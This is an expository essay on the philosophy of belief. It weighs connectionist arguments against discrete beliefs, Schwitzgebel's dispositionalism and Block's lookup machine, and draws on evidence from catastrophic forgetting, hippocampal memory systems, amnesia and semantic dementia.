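Some readers proposed that the belief that dogs have fur is the pattern of activation that the question produces in the hidden units (21, 75, 73 and 12 in Network A). Ramsey and colleagues replied that people have believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, usually without thinking about it, whereas the pattern exists only while the network is processing the question. Others identified the belief with the network's disposition to produce that pattern, which lasts just as a sugar cube stays soluble in a dry cupboard. Ramsey and colleagues granted that the disposition lasts, but because the same weights underlie all of the network's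 dispositions, they saw no way to say that one was active while another was not.

However, Network A is a poor test of whether a network can store facts separately, because its sixteen propositions all follow one rule. Fur, paws, fleas and legs go with dogs and cats, while scales, fins and gills go with fish. The input codes also differ between the two groups of properties, with four or six 1s in the first group and two in the second. A network that learned only this rule would answer all sixteen questions correctly, and would also correctly judge "cats have legs" and "cats have scales", the two new propositions that Network A got right. Ramsey and colleagues don't discuss this possibility. If Network A worked this way, it had only one regularity to store and didn't need a separate part for each proposition. Henry's belief that his keys are in the refrigerator, by contrast, doesn't follow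 from a general rule about keys.

### Which belief did the work

The philosopher Andy Clark thought that each superposed belief could still have its own causes and effects. Stich's *Do True Believers Exist?* sets out Clark's proposal and replies to it. Suppose someone sees a car crash and dials 999. They wouldn't have dialled if they hadn't believed there had been a crash, but they would have dialled even if they hadn't believed that cats have fur. Clark held that this difference makes the belief about the crash a cause of the call and the belief about cats irrelevant, and that nobody needs to find a separate part of the brain for either belief.

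Stich replied with the example of Clouseau. Suppose Clouseau reached his conclusion because of his belief about the train. Without that belief, he might have remembered that the hotel was closed and reached the same conclusion. Clark's test would then wrongly imply that the belief about the train was not a cause. Such cases are not unusual, because people often have several beliefs that would lead them to the same conclusion.

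This is a good objection to Clark's test, but another test is to work out how much each fact contributes to an answer. In the network with two weights, the cue for whether foxes have fur is (0.8, −0.6). The answer is 0.8 × 0.4 + (−0.6) × (−0.8) = +0.8, and both weights help to produce it. But the dog term, (1, 0), contributes all of the +0.8, while the fish term contributes −0.48 + 0.48, which is zero. The network has used what it stored about dogs and nothing that it stored about fish, although the two facts share a weight. This test depends only on what produced the answer, so it doesn't matter what would have happened if the network had lacked one of the facts.

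Forster and Saidel (1994), in *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology*, made the same general point with their own network. They took Ramsey and colleagues to assume that if the units and connections encoding one representation are active, everything else encoded in them must be active too, and offered their network as a counterexample. A defender of Ramsey and colleagues' argument can reply that anything with a separate role in such a network isn't really distributed, because separate roles reveal separate parts. But this reply makes "distributed" mean "impossible to separate", and it is an open question whether human memory, or any particular trained network, is distributed in that sense.

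The fox calculation is easy because the answer is a plain sum. In a network with hidden units, where each total passes through a curve, the effect of one fact can depend on which others are present, and there may be no single correct way to divide an answer among the facts. Even in the small network, most answers would depend a little on both facts. Corbi thinks it is often better to speak of the degree to which a representation is operating. People already talk this way to some extent, as when they say a decision was mostly about money, but they don't usually suppose that every belief plays a small part in every inference.

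### Learning one fact at a time

Henry will remember that the keys are in the refrigerator after hearing it once, but Network A needs a great deal of retraining to learn a new proposition. Critics objected that the network therefore can't be a serious model of human memory. Ramsey and colleagues said they had replies but didn't need them, because their thesis was only about what follows if such models are right. If the models are wrong, the thesis is true by default. This is logically correct, but it gives no reason to doubt that Henry has beliefs.

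Distributed storage doesn't by itself require slow learning. The network with two weights stores each fact in one step, but its answers weaken as it stores more overlapping facts. Repeated correction keeps the answers accurate but can disturb what the network has already learned.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on connectionism reports another objection, that Networks A and B can't even have a short-term memory because activation in them flows only from input to output. Later networks, such as language models, can use the fact about Henry's keys while it is in their context, but Henry will still know it next week. Some more lasting change must have taken place in him, and connectionists need to explain how it can happen after a single remark.

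### What believers have in common

Ramsey and colleagues also made an argument that doesn't depend on what causes any particular answer. Ordinary psychology treats people who believe that dogs have fur as a group it can generalise about. Networks A and B both store this information, as would a network trained on a few more or fewer propositions, but their weights need not share any feature that a connectionist could describe. Ramsey and colleagues argued that these networks therefore don't form a natural group for a connectionist.

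The similarity between networks may lie in their activation patterns rather than their weights. The philosopher Nicholas Shea has argued that the way a network's activation patterns cluster carries meaning, and clusters can match in networks with quite different weights. Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell trained networks of different structures on the same task and found much the same similarities and differences among the activation patterns within each network. If one network's patterns for dogs and cats are close together and far from its pattern for fish, the same tends to be true in the others. Psychologists could generalise about this shared property.

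Similarity between activation patterns may be harder to find between people. Two people know very different things about their own grandmothers, so the patterns in their brains could differ a great deal, as the philosopher Francisco Calvo Garzón has objected. The objection applies to any theory, network-based or not, that defines what a person means by everything that person knows. Similarity between activation patterns also doesn't answer the complaint that such patterns are too short-lived to be beliefs, but it does suggest that different weights can support the same lasting dispositions.

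### What people ordinarily assume about beliefs

In *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* (1995), Egan argues that the dispute rests on a mistake about ordinary psychology. She grants that people take beliefs to be internal states that cause behaviour, and she accepts something close to propositional modularity, but she denies that people have any view about how the brain realises those states. Ramsey and colleagues claim that no separate part of the network represents a given proposition, and infer that the representation of that proposition causes nothing. Egan points out that this follows only if a cause must be a separate part, which they never argue.

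She compares beliefs with genes. Geneticists say that a certain gene causes sickle cell anaemia, and she thinks they are right even if the structure that makes up the gene is of no special interest to biochemistry. The example is awkward, since biochemists know exactly which small change in the haemoglobin molecule causes the disease. But she is still right that a thing can be distinct and important in one science even if a more basic science has no name for it.

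Her evidence about ordinary psychology comes partly from children. By the age of six or seven, they can competently explain what people do by what they believe and want, but there is no sign that they have any opinion about whether the causes of behaviour are separate structures. Without a view of how the brain is organised, they could hardly be wrong about it. Still, this evidence doesn't show as much as she thinks, because a word may commit people to more than they have in mind when they use it. A child can use the word "gold" without any opinion about atoms, and a chemist can nevertheless show that the child's ring isn't gold.

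Egan thinks a system can have beliefs only if its behaviour comes from its own internal states. She imagines a robot that behaves exactly like a person because Martian scientists are moving it by remote control, and says it has no beliefs of its own. Discovering that most people were like this robot would show that ordinary psychology is false, but she thinks it would take a discovery about that strange to do so.

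She and Corbi both think that Ramsey and colleagues overstate how separate beliefs are, even in ordinary thinking. Someone who forgets that he unplugged the phone also forgets that he unplugged something, so he has lost at least two beliefs. Corbi adds that beliefs depend on a background of other beliefs, desires and skills, and concludes that they are only moderately discrete. He thinks a network made of partly independent smaller networks could be moderately discrete too. This weakens the argument considerably, because it would then work only if the beliefs in Network A were not even moderately discrete. But it doesn't fully answer the Clouseau example, because there can be a fact about whether he used his belief about the hotel or his belief about the train even if both depend on a great deal of shared background.

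Clark went further in his later work and denied that ordinary psychology needs beliefs to be causes in any straightforward way. He adopted Dennett's idea that to have beliefs is to behave in ways that others can reliably predict by attributing beliefs. This would seem to make the robot that the Martians control a believer, so he added that a believer must be able to judge that it has misapplied a concept, and must sometimes have conscious experiences involving the concepts it uses. Stich replied that his cat could hardly meet the first of these conditions, but that his family would insist that it has beliefs.

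Stich had come to think that philosophers, himself included, should stop announcing what ordinary people assume about beliefs. Psychologists who studied ordinary ideas about how objects move found them surprising, and ordinary ideas about the mind may be surprising too. He also doubted that knowing what people assume would settle whether beliefs exist. If researchers showed that much of it is false, one could say that there are no beliefs, as there is no caloric, or that there are beliefs and people were wrong about them, as Ptolemy was about the planets. By 1991 Stich thought that in cases like this there is generally no fact about which description is correct, so eliminativism, the claim that there are no beliefs, is probably neither true nor false.

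## The view that believing is a matter of dispositions

Ramsey and colleagues took a belief to be a state inside a person that helps to cause what the person does. Dispositionalists think that believing something is just being disposed to act, think and feel in certain ways, much as a glass is fragile because it would break if dropped. If dispositionalists are right, a discovery that human memory works like Network A would explain how people come to have their dispositions, and people would still have all their beliefs.

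The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) illustrates the idea with an alien, Rudolfo, who steps out of a spacecraft and settles into American life as a tax lawyer, football fan and Democratic Party activist. It seems natural to say he believes that a field goal is worth three points, even though nobody knows what goes on inside his head. Perhaps no creature could behave like that without representations much like ours. A dispositionalist can accept this but still hold that the representations matter only because they produce the behaviour.

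### Dispositional stereotypes

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle wrote in 1949 that someone who believes the ice is dangerously thin will readily say so, but will also skate warily, shudder and imagine disasters. Many dispositionalists of the time hoped to define belief entirely in terms of outward behaviour, but this turned out to be very hard. People who believe it will rain take an umbrella only if they also think it will keep them dry and they want to stay dry. The definition therefore has to mention other beliefs and desires, which are the kind of thing it was supposed to explain. Some beliefs also hardly show in behaviour. A Muscovite who thought in 1937 that Stalin's purges were wrong had good reason to keep quiet.

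Schwitzgebel (2002), in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, kept the view that believing is a matter of dispositions but gave up trying to define belief without mentioning the mind. He starts from stereotypes, which are clusters of properties that people tend to associate with something. Tigers are stereotypically striped and four-legged, though a white tiger with three legs is still a tiger. Some stereotypes consist of dispositions. A hot-tempered person gets angry over small things and takes a long time to calm down, and having a hot temper just means fitting this description well enough.

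Schwitzgebel thinks believing works the same way. Someone who believes that there is beer in the fridge is disposed to say so, to go to the fridge when they want a beer, and to offer one to a thirsty guest. They would feel surprised to find none there. They would also conclude, if it mattered, that there is beer in the house. He calls these behavioural, phenomenal (concerning conscious experience) and cognitive dispositions. No single disposition is necessary or sufficient for the belief. Someone who has them all has the belief, and someone who has none doesn't. For people in between, whether they count as believing it depends on how many of the dispositions they have, how central those are, and why anyone is asking. In a later blog post, *Dispositionalism vs. Representationalism* (2022), he allows that scientists might construct the stereotype instead of taking it from ordinary psychology.

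The dispositions hold only if nothing gets in the way. If Joe is stingy with his beer and tells a guest that he has none, his lie doesn't count against his believing that there is beer in the fridge. Schwitzgebel doubts that anyone could list every such excuse, but points out that the same is true of the generalisation that Los Angeles traffic slows down around five o'clock, which fails on holidays and in freak snowstorms. The account is circular, because to excuse Joe one has to know that he was lying, and so that he believes he has beer. This would ruin a definition of belief, but Schwitzgebel is only trying to say when it is right to describe someone as believing a particular thing, taking the rest of their mind for granted. Moore and Botterill (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, argue that adding inner responses and softening the account with stereotypes doesn't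 save dispositionalism.

### Interpretationism

Dennett holds that to have beliefs is to behave in ways that others can predict by attributing beliefs, a view called *interpretationism* that Clark adopted in his later work. Dennett distinguishes three ways of predicting what someone will do. We can predict a diver's path through the air from the laws of physics, and we can predict that a jogger's pulse will rise on a hill by knowing what hearts are for. But if Heddy is boarding up her windows, making phone calls and buying provisions, neither method helps much, and it is far easier to suppose that she believes a hurricane may be coming and wants to be safe. Dennett calls this third method the *intentional stance*. He thinks Heddy has the belief because attributing it to her captures a real pattern in her behavior that the other methods miss.

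On this view, beliefs are real in roughly the way the equator is real. It can be true that a country lies on the equator, even though the equator is not a physical line.

Interpretationism differs most clearly from Schwitzgebel's view in the case of the philosopher Galen Strawson's "weather watchers", imaginary beings that think about the weather but can never act on those thoughts. Schwitzgebel counts them as believers because they feel and reason as believers do. An interpretationist, who relies on observable behaviour, would have nothing to interpret. Dennett attributes beliefs to machines more readily than Schwitzgebel does. He accepts that a sophisticated chess computer would have beliefs if it were easier to predict its moves by supposing that it wants to protect its queen than by studying its program. On Schwitzgebel's account, the computer would be a poor match for any belief, assuming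 it feels nothing.

An interpreter also has to consider the whole person at once. The philosopher Donald Davidson, the other leading interpretationist, imagined meeting someone whose language is unknown and having to work out what their words mean, what they believe and what they want, all together. Two incompatible interpretations might fit everything the stranger does equally well, and Davidson and Dennett both say there may then be no fact about which is right. Schwitzgebel takes one belief at a time and asks how well the person fits its stereotype, so in his account uncertainty about whether someone holds a belief usually arises because they fit the stereotype only partly.

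### Between believing and not believing

After Schwitzgebel moved out of an apartment in Berkeley, he could at first recite its telephone number easily. Later it took effort, and then he needed a prompt. He expected that in time he would only be able to pick it out from a list, and eventually not even that. It is hard to say when he stopped believing that this was the number. With the right prompt he could still be completely sure of it, so his confidence hadn't simply faded. He thinks that people in this state are in between believing and not believing, and that the best one can do is describe which dispositions they still have. He says the same of a person who slowly forgets an acquaintance's name over a lifetime.

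Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum respond to such cases by distinguishing losing a belief from losing access to it. They think the cases look indeterminate only because they are described in too little detail, and that experiments on what the person can recall and recognise could show which kind of loss has occurred.

This is a good reply to the claim that representationalists can't describe gradual forgetting. But unless we read the brain directly, the evidence that something is still stored is also evidence of a disposition, such as one to recognise the name or relearn it quickly. So the two sides can agree on every result and still disagree about whether a trace that shows up only in faster relearning counts as a belief.

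In another case, a man called Ben reads in an email that a bridge is closed, but later drives towards it anyway, remembering the email only as he gets near. *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief* says that Ben has two belief-like states, one guiding his thinking and the other his driving, and asks which of them are beliefs. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum say that he had stored the belief that the bridge was closed but failed to access it. That seems right, since he remembers without reading the email again. It is less clear that he also believed the bridge was open. He may only have been driving his usual route, just as Cummins's expert checks the plug without consulting a rule about it.

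The most disputed example is Juliet, a white academic who sincerely argues that all races are equal, but is more surprised when a Black student writes an excellent essay than when another student does. *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* argues that "believe" is a vague word, and that a careful description of Juliet would neither assert nor deny that she believes in equality. *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief* adds that full belief requires more than sincere agreement, since one must also "walk the walk". Representationalists who accept fragmentation say that Juliet has two contradictory beliefs in separate stores.

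Schwitzgebel describes a similar case, and the two sides disagree about what is left to explain in it. Geraldine usually denies that her son Adam smokes marijuana, and means it. Yet she is afraid and suspicious when he comes home late with bloodshot eyes, and in some moods she would tell her therapist that he smokes. Over lunch she criticises a friend's parenting because the friend's daughter uses drugs. Schwitzgebel thinks that once all these dispositions are described, "the case is closed", and there is no further question about what Geraldine really believes.

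Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think that this leaves out why she is so hard on her friend. They draw on the theory of *cognitive dissonance*, according to which contradictory beliefs cause discomfort that people try to relieve, often without realising it. The conversation reminds Geraldine of both her beliefs about Adam, and judging her friend makes her feel better. This explains her harshness, which a list of dispositions doesn't, though the explanation might work just as well if she suspected that Adam smoked and desperately wished that he didn't. Schwitzgebel also accepts that researchers can ask why a person fits a stereotype only in part, but he doesn't think their answers would reveal a hidden belief.

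### Eight planets and fewer than 127

Schwitzgebel's endless list of beliefs about the planets is a problem for anyone who thinks that each belief is a stored item. The list includes the beliefs that there are fewer than nine planets and that there are fewer than 127. In *A Dispositional Approach to the Attitudes*, Schwitzgebel (2013) also asks whether someone who believes that there are eight planets has odder beliefs, such as that there are eight known planet-like things within half a light year and that Shakespeare probably underestimated the number of planets.

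Dispositionalists don't have to explain how the head could store all these beliefs. Someone who would agree at once that there are fewer than nine planets, and would be astonished to learn otherwise, fits the stereotype for believing it. Most people fit the stereotype less well for the claim about Shakespeare, because they would have to stop and think about what astronomers knew in his day. Dispositionalists don't have to say exactly where the list of a person's beliefs ends.

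Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, who propose to settle such questions by timing people's answers, admit that stored beliefs aren't always quicker to use than inferred ones. Remembering the password for a website one hasn't visited in a while may take longer than working out that there are more atoms in the universe than there have been presidents called Bush. So the speed of an answer doesn't show whether a person had stored it or inferred it.

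Some representationalists hold that people literally believe only what they have stored, so on their view someone who has never thought about the number 127 doesn't yet believe that there are fewer than 127 planets. They accept that representationalism conflicts with ordinary judgments about who believes what, but they would rather trust the science. Other representationalists count such beliefs as tacit, which raises a different difficulty. Dennett described a chess program that nearly always tries to bring its queen out early, though nothing in the program states or comes close to implying this aim. A representationalist who counts any belief-like pattern of behaviour as a belief, whatever is stored, has more or less become a dispositionalist.

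The example is a stronger objection to storing each belief as a separate sentence than to representations in general. One drawing of the solar system with eight planets shows that there are fewer than nine and fewer than 127, without a separate mark for each number. The example also shows that a finite brain ready to give endlessly many answers must have some way of producing them, and dispositionalists leave open what that is.

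### Dispositions and what produces them

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum press this point as an objection about causes. A glass breaks because something hits it and its structure makes it shatter, not because of its fragility alone. They ask what corresponds to that structure when a belief leads to an action. They argue that it could hardly be one type of brain state for each belief, since neuroscientists have found no such types. They conclude that it must be a mental representation, in which case the dispositionalist has accepted the rival theory.

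Critics of dispositionalism cite an experiment from the 1950s in which people sorted a deck of cards. People told to make a pile of the spades and clubs were much faster and made fewer mistakes than people told to make a pile of the cards that were neither diamonds nor hearts, even though both groups had to pick out the same cards. The natural explanation is that people in the second group represented their task with "not" in it, and had to translate each card into those terms. A dispositionalist can say only that believing one has the second task involves being disposed to sort slowly.

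Schwitzgebel gives what he calls an implementational answer, that people may have their dispositions because they store and use representations, as representationalists suppose. Anyone with the right representations would then have the right dispositions, and the two views would differ only on marginal or imaginary cases such as Rudolfo. The card experiment would be a discovery about how people's dispositions arise. This answer fits his earlier remark that he meant his account to supplement representational approaches, not replace them.

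He nevertheless thinks this answer concedes too much. Suppose he believes that his daughter is at school, that she is at JFK Elementary, that Kate is at JFK Elementary, and that Kate is in Ms. Salinas's class. If only one of these beliefs is stored and he derives the others from it, it is hard to see how anyone could find out which. In *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!* he complains that representationalists mistake a cartoon sketch of the mind for the real thing. He also thinks people want an account of belief because they care about how others act and what they experience, so beings like us in these respects should count as believers whatever their inner workings. He says he would abandon dispositionalism if scientists ever found the structure that people have when they believe that a daughter is at school.

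The example of his daughter is a good argument against the idea that each belief is stored as one sentence, but being unable to tell which of several sentences is stored doesn't show that none is. His other reason depends on what one wants to use the word "belief" for. Explaining what keeps Henry ready to look in the refrigerator, even after a night's sleep, still requires studying memory, which might store the information as sentences, maps or connection strengths.

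Schwitzgebel's account fits Corbi's view that beliefs are only moderately discrete. The disposition to conclude that there is something in the fridge is part of the stereotype for believing that there is beer in the fridge, and also of the stereotype for believing that there is something in it. The two beliefs therefore overlap, however the brain stores them.

### A machine that looks everything up

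*Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), by the philosopher Ned Block, describes a machine that behaves sensibly without thinking. Block was arguing against the idea that intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone types. People could type only finitely many different conversations in an hour. Block imagines a huge team listing every one in which one party's replies make sense, perhaps by asking what Block's Aunt Bertha would say, and recording the list on tape. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. When the person replies, it finds the conversations that begin with those three lines, and so on.

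The machine would talk like Aunt Bertha for an hour, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". Somebody on the team thought of every joke it makes. He compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other.

No one could build Block's machine. Block supposes that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of twenty words and that an hour's conversation contains about a hundred sentences, which makes (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰, or 10¹⁵⁰⁰, possible conversations. Writing only one reply to each thing the person might type would reduce the number to about 10⁷⁵⁰, still far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ particles in the universe. Block thinks the machine's impossibility doesn't matter, because an imaginary counterexample is enough to refute a claim about what intelligence is. It matters more for Schwitzgebel, who offers his account as a useful way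 of thinking about people and not as the ultimate truth about belief. The size of the tape also shows why any real thinker has to work some things out. Otherwise it would need an entry for whether there are fewer than 127 planets, and for every other such question, at every point in a conversation where someone might ask.

If outward behaviour were all that mattered, the machine would share many of Aunt Bertha's beliefs. It has no hands to open a refrigerator, but Block argues that a robot could use the same method, since its senses could distinguish only finitely many situations. An interpretationist seems bound to say that the robot has beliefs, because the best way to predict what it will do, short of searching the tape, is to ask what Aunt Bertha would think.

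Schwitzgebel's account gives a more plausible result, because the robot would presumably feel no surprise at an empty refrigerator and would never draw a conclusion in private. But it would outwardly behave just like a person, and we deny that it draws conclusions because we know how it works. Someone who includes cognitive dispositions in the stereotype therefore can't treat a believer's inner workings as irrelevant. This concession is limited, since it rules out a lookup table without requiring any particular kind of storage. Block also thinks that Martians could be intelligent even if they processed information very differently from us.

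The machine does not support the view that beliefs are stored sentences either. Its tape consists of sentences and is separate from the mechanism that searches it, but no single entry records Aunt Bertha's opinion about where she left her keys. That opinion is spread across a vast number of conversations, and the team would have to rewrite all of them to change it. Representationalists can agree that the machine has no beliefs, because they require a stored sentence to be available for reasoning and planning, and the machine only copies its sentences out.

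## Evidence from learning, forgetting and brain damage

Dispositionalists leave open how the brain keeps people ready to act on what they believe. Philosophers have mostly approached this question through imaginary cases, such as Henry waking from a nap with exactly one belief gone. Learning experiments and brain damage provide real, though messier, cases of people gaining and losing knowledge of facts.

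### Learning something new without losing the old

In 1989 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a neural network on 17 sums that involve adding one until it got them all right, then trained it on the sums that involve adding two. As French (1999) reports in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, its score on the old sums fell from 100% to 20% within five rounds of the new training, to 1% after ten, and to zero after fifteen.

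When people learn something new, they forget old material more gradually than neural networks do. In a 1959 experiment, people learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives, such as "dax" with "regal", and then to pair the same syllables with different adjectives. After learning the new pairs as well as they were going to, they could still recall more than half of the old ones. McCloskey and Cohen gave a neural network a similar task, and it lost nearly all the old pairs before it got a single new one right.

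The two-weight network that learned whether dogs and fish have fur shows why. Suppose it has learned only about dogs, so its weights are (1, 0) and it answers +1 for them. For fish, whose cue is (0.6, 0.8), it answers 0.6 when it should answer −1. The error is −1.6, so the trainer adds −1.6 times the cue to the weights, which makes them (0.04, −1.28). The network now answers −1 for fish, but its answer for dogs has dropped from 1 to 0.04, because the correction used only the error for fish.

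If the trainer instead keeps alternating between the two questions, the answer for dogs recovers. It reaches 0.65, 0.88 and 0.96 after the next three corrections for fish. The weights again settle at (1, −2), where both answers are right. Psychologists call this mixing of old and new material *interleaved learning*. It is slow but does little lasting damage.

French attributes the problem to shared weights, which also make these networks useful. Because facts share weights, a network can apply what it learned about dogs to foxes, but a correction about fish can also spoil what it learned about dogs. Several researchers reduced the damage by making the network's patterns for different items overlap less, but the networks then generalised less well. The problem has persisted since the small networks of the 1980s. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) describes modern deep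 networks as almost completely unable to learn one thing after another as people do.

This contrast slightly overstates the difference between networks and people. Some networks that failed every test on their old material could relearn it very quickly, so the new training had not erased everything, though other networks lost more. Networks that had already learned the regularities of a subject also forgot much less when trained on new examples of it, and adults have already learned a great deal before any experiment. Real brains can also forget badly. French describes rats that learned to expect food after 40 seconds and then after 8. When the experimenters went back to 40 seconds, the earlier training gave the rats no advantage. Rats that had learned both intervals together could switch between them quickly.

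People can learn a fact from one telling, which seems to support representationalism, because adding a sentence to a database leaves the other sentences unchanged. But a plain database would have kept all the old word pairs, and people forgot many of them after learning new ones. Representationalists can reply that the old pairs are still stored and that the new ones interfere with retrieving them. Connectionists have a harder problem, because a single network with shared weights, corrected one error at a time, can't be all there is to human memory.

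### A fast system and a slow one

McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995), in *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex*, proposed that the brain solves the problem by having two kinds of memory. The neocortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, learns slowly and does most of the thinking. The hippocampus, a curved structure deep in each temporal lobe, learns fast. On their account, a new fact passes from one to the other roughly as follows:

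1. Hearing the fact produces a pattern of activity across the neocortex. The hippocampus at once records a compressed version by making large changes to its own synapses. It uses few neurons for each memory, and mostly different ones, so a new memory disturbs the others very little.
2. A reminder, or just random activity during rest, later sets off part of the record. The hippocampus fills in the remainder and makes the neocortex produce something like the original pattern again.
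3. Each of these repetitions slightly changes the connections in the neocortex. They come mixed with other memories and with new experience, so the neocortex learns by interleaving.
4. After enough repetitions, the neocortex can produce the pattern without the hippocampus.

McClelland and colleagues tested the reasoning behind this on a network that Rumelhart had built to complete simple statements. Given "robin" and "can", for example, it had to switch on "grow", "move" and "fly". Once it had learned the statements, they taught it that penguins are birds that can swim but cannot fly. When they presented the penguin repeatedly on its own, the network learned the facts quickly, but came to treat all animals, and to some extent plants, as things that swim and don't fly. When they mixed the penguin in with the old statements, the network learned far more slowly, but this barely affected what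 it had already learned.

The hippocampus also appears to replay experience. Matthew Wilson and McNaughton recorded from 50 to 100 hippocampal cells at a time while rats slept, explored a new place, and slept again. Cells that fired together during exploration also tended to fire together in the later sleep, but not in the earlier sleep. McClelland and colleagues admitted there was little direct evidence that this replay reached the neocortex.

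Studies of animals with damage to the hippocampus support the idea that memories change over time. In three studies that McClelland and colleagues discuss, animals remembered *better* when more time had passed between learning and the damage. If the brain made both a short-lived and a lasting copy at the moment of learning, and neither changed afterward except by fading, the lasting copy would be no better after a month than after a day. Something must have strengthened the lasting copy in the meantime.

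The theory partly supports the idea that beliefs are stored separately from reasoning. The hippocampus is distinct from most of the brain's reasoning machinery, and it can take in one item without disrupting the rest. But McClelland and colleagues describe networks like the neocortex as "monolithic", because they store knowledge in the same connections that process information. If they are right, what Henry heard this morning about his keys is in something like a separate store, while his knowledge of what refrigerators are for is in the part of the brain he uses to think about them.

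Later research has made the division less clear. People can pick up regularities in minutes, which is much too fast for a slow-learning neocortex. *Evidence for complementary learning systems within the hippocampus* (2026) therefore explores a proposal that the hippocampus itself contains two systems, one that keeps events apart and one that finds what they have in common.

Spens and Burgess (2026), in *Hippocampo-neocortical interaction as compressive retrieval-augmented generation*, simulate the neocortex with language models and the hippocampus with a separate network that stores and retrieves patterns. The simulated hippocampus stores a string of numbers that captures the gist of an event, plus the details the language model predicted poorly. To remember the event, the system places this material in the language model's context, and the model fills in the rest from what it has already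 learned. Replayed memories also train the language model, which gradually learns the main facts of an event and loses the details.

The simulated memories drift towards the model's predictions, as people's drift towards their expectations. This is a reason to think that remembering involves reconstruction, though a simulation can't show that the brain uses the same method. The simulation also shows that a separate store need not be readable by itself, because the gist can be interpreted only with the particular network that unpacks it. Representationalists who say that the mind stores sentences ready to use would have to say either that at most recent memories are stored this way, or that the unpacked version is the real belief.

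### Amnesia

Much of the evidence for the two systems comes from people with damage to the hippocampus. The best known was H.M., whose surgeon removed large parts of the hippocampus and the surrounding tissue on both sides of his brain to treat his epilepsy. Afterwards H.M. could hold a conversation and reason normally, and he seemed to retain what he had learned long before the operation, but he could remember almost nothing new.

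Researchers tried to teach the amnesic patient H.M. the meanings of eight rare words, such as "quotidian" and "manumit". Healthy people learned the words in about seven rounds on average, according to *Semantic Memory and the Hippocampus* (Duff, Covington and colleagues, 2020). H.M. had learned none when the researchers stopped after twenty rounds, and they estimated that he would have needed 335. In another experiment, amnesic patients studied forty statements such as "medicine cured hiccup" and then tried to supply the last word of each. They went from 0% to 19% correct, while healthy people scored above 75%.

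Damage to the hippocampus affects memory for old facts much less than memory for new ones. Science News' *Neural Recall* describes six adults with damage largely limited to the hippocampus who could still recall facts they had learned more than ten years before the damage. They had lost most of what they learned in the decade before it and remembered little from the time since.

A person can lose the ability to add facts to memory and still think well, so whatever adds facts is separate from whatever reasons. This doesn't show that old facts are in a store of their own. A representationalist can say that the hippocampus writes new sentences into an archive elsewhere, while McClelland and colleagues would say that old facts have become part of the connections people think with. Both accounts predict that old facts survive and can explain the loss of facts learned in the decade before the damage,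 though the representationalist has to assume that writing to the archive takes years.

Duff and colleagues doubt that the old knowledge is intact. They describe amnesic patients who rated common words as familiar as healthy people did, but listed on average only half as many features of things like shirts. In another study, researchers asked patients to name 1,458 photographs, where earlier studies had used about a hundred or fewer. The patients named fewer correctly than healthy people did, and more often gave a general label, such as "bird" for a cardinal. The hippocampus may therefore help to maintain general knowledge for life, in which case the idea that facts move from one part of the brain to another is too simple.

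### Growing up without a working hippocampus

Some children whose hippocampi are damaged early in life still learn many facts, which suggests that not every fact enters the brain through the hippocampus. *Differential effects of early hippocampal pathology on episodic and semantic memory* (Vargha-Khadem, Gadian and colleagues, 1997) describes three young people whose hippocampi were around half the normal size. The damage occurred at birth in one, by the age of four in another and at nine in the third. They had great trouble remembering the events of their daily lives, but all three went to mainstream schools, and their language and factual knowledge were low-average to average.

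Later studies found the same pattern in more people. A group of 18 had an average IQ of 95 but averaged only 61 on a comparable memory scale, against 108 for healthy people of similar background. Elward and Vargha-Khadem (2018), in *Semantic memory in developmental amnesia*, describe how one of them, Jon, climbed 171 steps at an underground station on the way to their laboratory because the lift was out of order. When he arrived, he said that he had taken the lift. Asked how he knew, he replied, "I always take the lift!"

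Jon had not taken the lift that day, so his belief that he had can't have been a record of the event. He seems to have inferred it on the spot from a general belief about his habits, and he was as sure of it as if he had remembered it. A sincere, immediate report is therefore weak evidence that someone has stored what they report. Dispositionalists can add that when he answered, Jon fitted the stereotype of a man who believes he took the lift, however he came to fit it.

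Such patients learn slowly in formal experiments. In one, healthy people could reliably recall a set of new facts after three rounds, while Jon knew only half of them after six. Twelve weeks after the first lesson, Jon recalled 17% of its facts and 33% of those from the second, compared with 20% and 41% for the healthy participants. They had lost most of their lead by forgetting quickly, perhaps because they had been relying on memories of the lessons themselves.

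*Slowly learned but not forgotten* (Pauly‐Takacs and Moulin, 2025) describes CJ, a boy who developed amnesia after brain tumours and their treatment. CJ and his younger sister spent three weekly sessions learning what twelve abbreviations stood for, such as NCP for National Car Parks. CJ needed far more repetition than his sister, but five years later he still knew nine of the twelve, while she knew three. He did not know where he had learned them, and said he had known NCP for nine years, from going to the car park. His sister could remember the lessons even for abbreviations whose meanings she had forgotten.

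This evidence comes from one boy compared with one healthy child, and he may have come across some of the abbreviations elsewhere during the five years. Parts of his brain other than the hippocampus had also shrunk. Still, his case clearly shows that a person can remember a fact but forget the occasion of learning it. His sister sometimes showed the reverse.

Researchers disagree about what these cases imply about the hippocampus. Elward and Vargha-Khadem think that a young brain can reorganise so that the neocortex learns facts directly, a little at a time. Duff and colleagues reply that in the laboratory such patients learn slowly, much as adults with amnesia do, and that there is no repeatable case of someone learning facts fully normally without a hippocampus. McClelland and colleagues' theory can account for slow learning from many repetitions at school and at home. It less easily accounts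 for Valentine, an amnesic teenager who remembered her teachers' names and other recent facts about her life better than healthy people her age, apparently without years of repetition.

### Losing the specific before the general

In semantic dementia, a disease that shrinks the front of the temporal lobes, people gradually forget what things are, not just what they are called. *An update on semantic dementia* describes patients who can repeat the word "violin" without knowing what it means, and who fail tests that use no words, such as matching objects with their colours or uses.

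Patients forget rare things before common ones and specific things before general ones. *Frontotemporal dementias* gives the example of patients who can name a cat, a dog and a horse but not a tiger or a zebra, and who may call the tiger a cat or just an animal.

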